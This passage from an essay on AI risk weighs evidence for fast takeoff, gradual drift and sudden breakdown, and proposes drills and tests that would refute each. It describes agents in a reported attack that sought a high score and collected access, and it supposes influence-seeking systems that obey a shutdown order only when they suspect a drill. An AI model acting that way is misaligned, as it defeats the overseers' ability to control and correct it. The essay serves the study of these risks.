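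The evidence is weak, partly because a slow takeoff would also include a doubling in pace and partly because AI's performance looks much less impressive in everyday work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the task lengths estimated from benchmarks were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. The original AI 2027 scenario's figures were more than 110 times too high in both cases.

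A constant 33-fold gap would only delay a fast takeoff, by about 18 months at one doubling every 3.6 months. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's figure rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This counts against a fast takeoff unless staff were giving the agents harder work as the agents improved. OpenAI could check this by having its new models repeat a fixed sample of the tasks from June.

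**Internal models.** People at OpenAI and Anthropic have described unreleased models that are far more powerful than the public ones. That fits a fast takeoff, but every developer has better models in testing than on sale. In a fast takeoff, the gap should widen, and outsiders would need comparable scores from at least two dates to check. METR saw scores for Anthropic's internal models, so the company could probably disclose whether the gap is widening without revealing how it built the models.

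The third row is unknown because the worst incidents so far are much smaller than the harms in any of the accounts. The Hugging Face attack began inside a laboratory, as we would expect in a fast takeoff, although it didn't follow a sudden leap to superhuman ability. Other harms, such as advice that people regret following, came from a product in wide use. If both kinds keep happening, it will be important to track which kind grows.

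The evidence for the fourth row is mixed. Shared errors and escalation in simulated crises support the mechanism behind sudden breakdown, but researchers know much less about the permissions that power companies, banks and hospitals give their AI systems.

The evidence on motives is mixed. Redwood Research concluded that the models in the Hugging Face attack wanted a high score, and this fits gradual drift, in which systems pursue what people can measure. The agents that collected access for the group behaved more like the systems in Christiano's account of sudden breakdown. METR also investigated the agents' behaviour, and more reviews of this kind would help because one incident is a very small sample.

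The fall in hiring favours gradual drift over sudden breakdown and fast takeoff, since neither of those requires people to lose bargaining power in advance. But it doesn't favour drift over ordinary technological change. In the example with four possibilities, drift and ordinary technological change would become more probable by the same amount, while sudden breakdown and fast takeoff would become less probable.

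The easiest unknown to investigate would be whether people can still reverse their decisions, because a drill can test this without access to an AI company's secrets. A finance ministry could begin by running the drill in one office, one day a year. The first result would mean little by itself, but after five years officials would know whether the office was taking longer to recover.

### What should make someone give up each account?

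People who believe in gradual drift should abandon that view if long reliance on AI doesn't reduce people's ability to take back control. The best evidence would come from institutions that had used AI heavily for ten years. It would count against drift if their staff still caught the AI's mistakes as often as at the start and could resume the work as quickly, and if strikes and votes still changed what the institutions did. Higher incomes would not be enough, since Christiano expects people to get richer while they lose influence.

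A sudden breakdown requires a failure from which society can't recover. People who expect one should abandon that view if essential services repeatedly survive losing all their AI at once, in conditions as difficult as a real crisis. In tests of this, staff would have to cut the systems' power or network connections themselves, because an influence-seeking system might obey an order to stop only when it suspected a drill. If people could always regain control, such a system would gain little by breaking away. Proof that no deployed system seeks influence would be weaker evidence against a sudden breakdown, since systems without hidden goals could still fail together.

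The countries most at risk may be the least able to run such a test. A government could reduce the danger by testing one region at a time, with engineers from elsewhere ready to help. But regional tests wouldn't show what would happen if the helpers' systems failed too. Several successful tests would therefore weaken the case for sudden breakdown without refuting it.

A missed forecast date isn't enough to refute a fast takeoff. Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated from Anthropic's figures that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. If this doesn't happen, people who expect a fast takeoff should expect it later, but they could still reasonably expect it to be fast.

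Proponents of a fast takeoff should give up that account if AI does nearly all the research at a leading company for two years and progress doesn't keep accelerating. This would mean that, with a fixed supply of chips, each doubling in the efficiency of the company's software takes at least as long as the one before. In the simple model of an intelligence explosion, r would then be no higher than 1.

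But if the believers are right, this test could cause the catastrophe. A company could run a safer test earlier by slowing the growth of its computing power and checking whether progress slows in proportion, as Whitfill and colleagues predict. The slowdown would probably have to last longer than a few months, because ideas from earlier experiments could keep progress going for a while.
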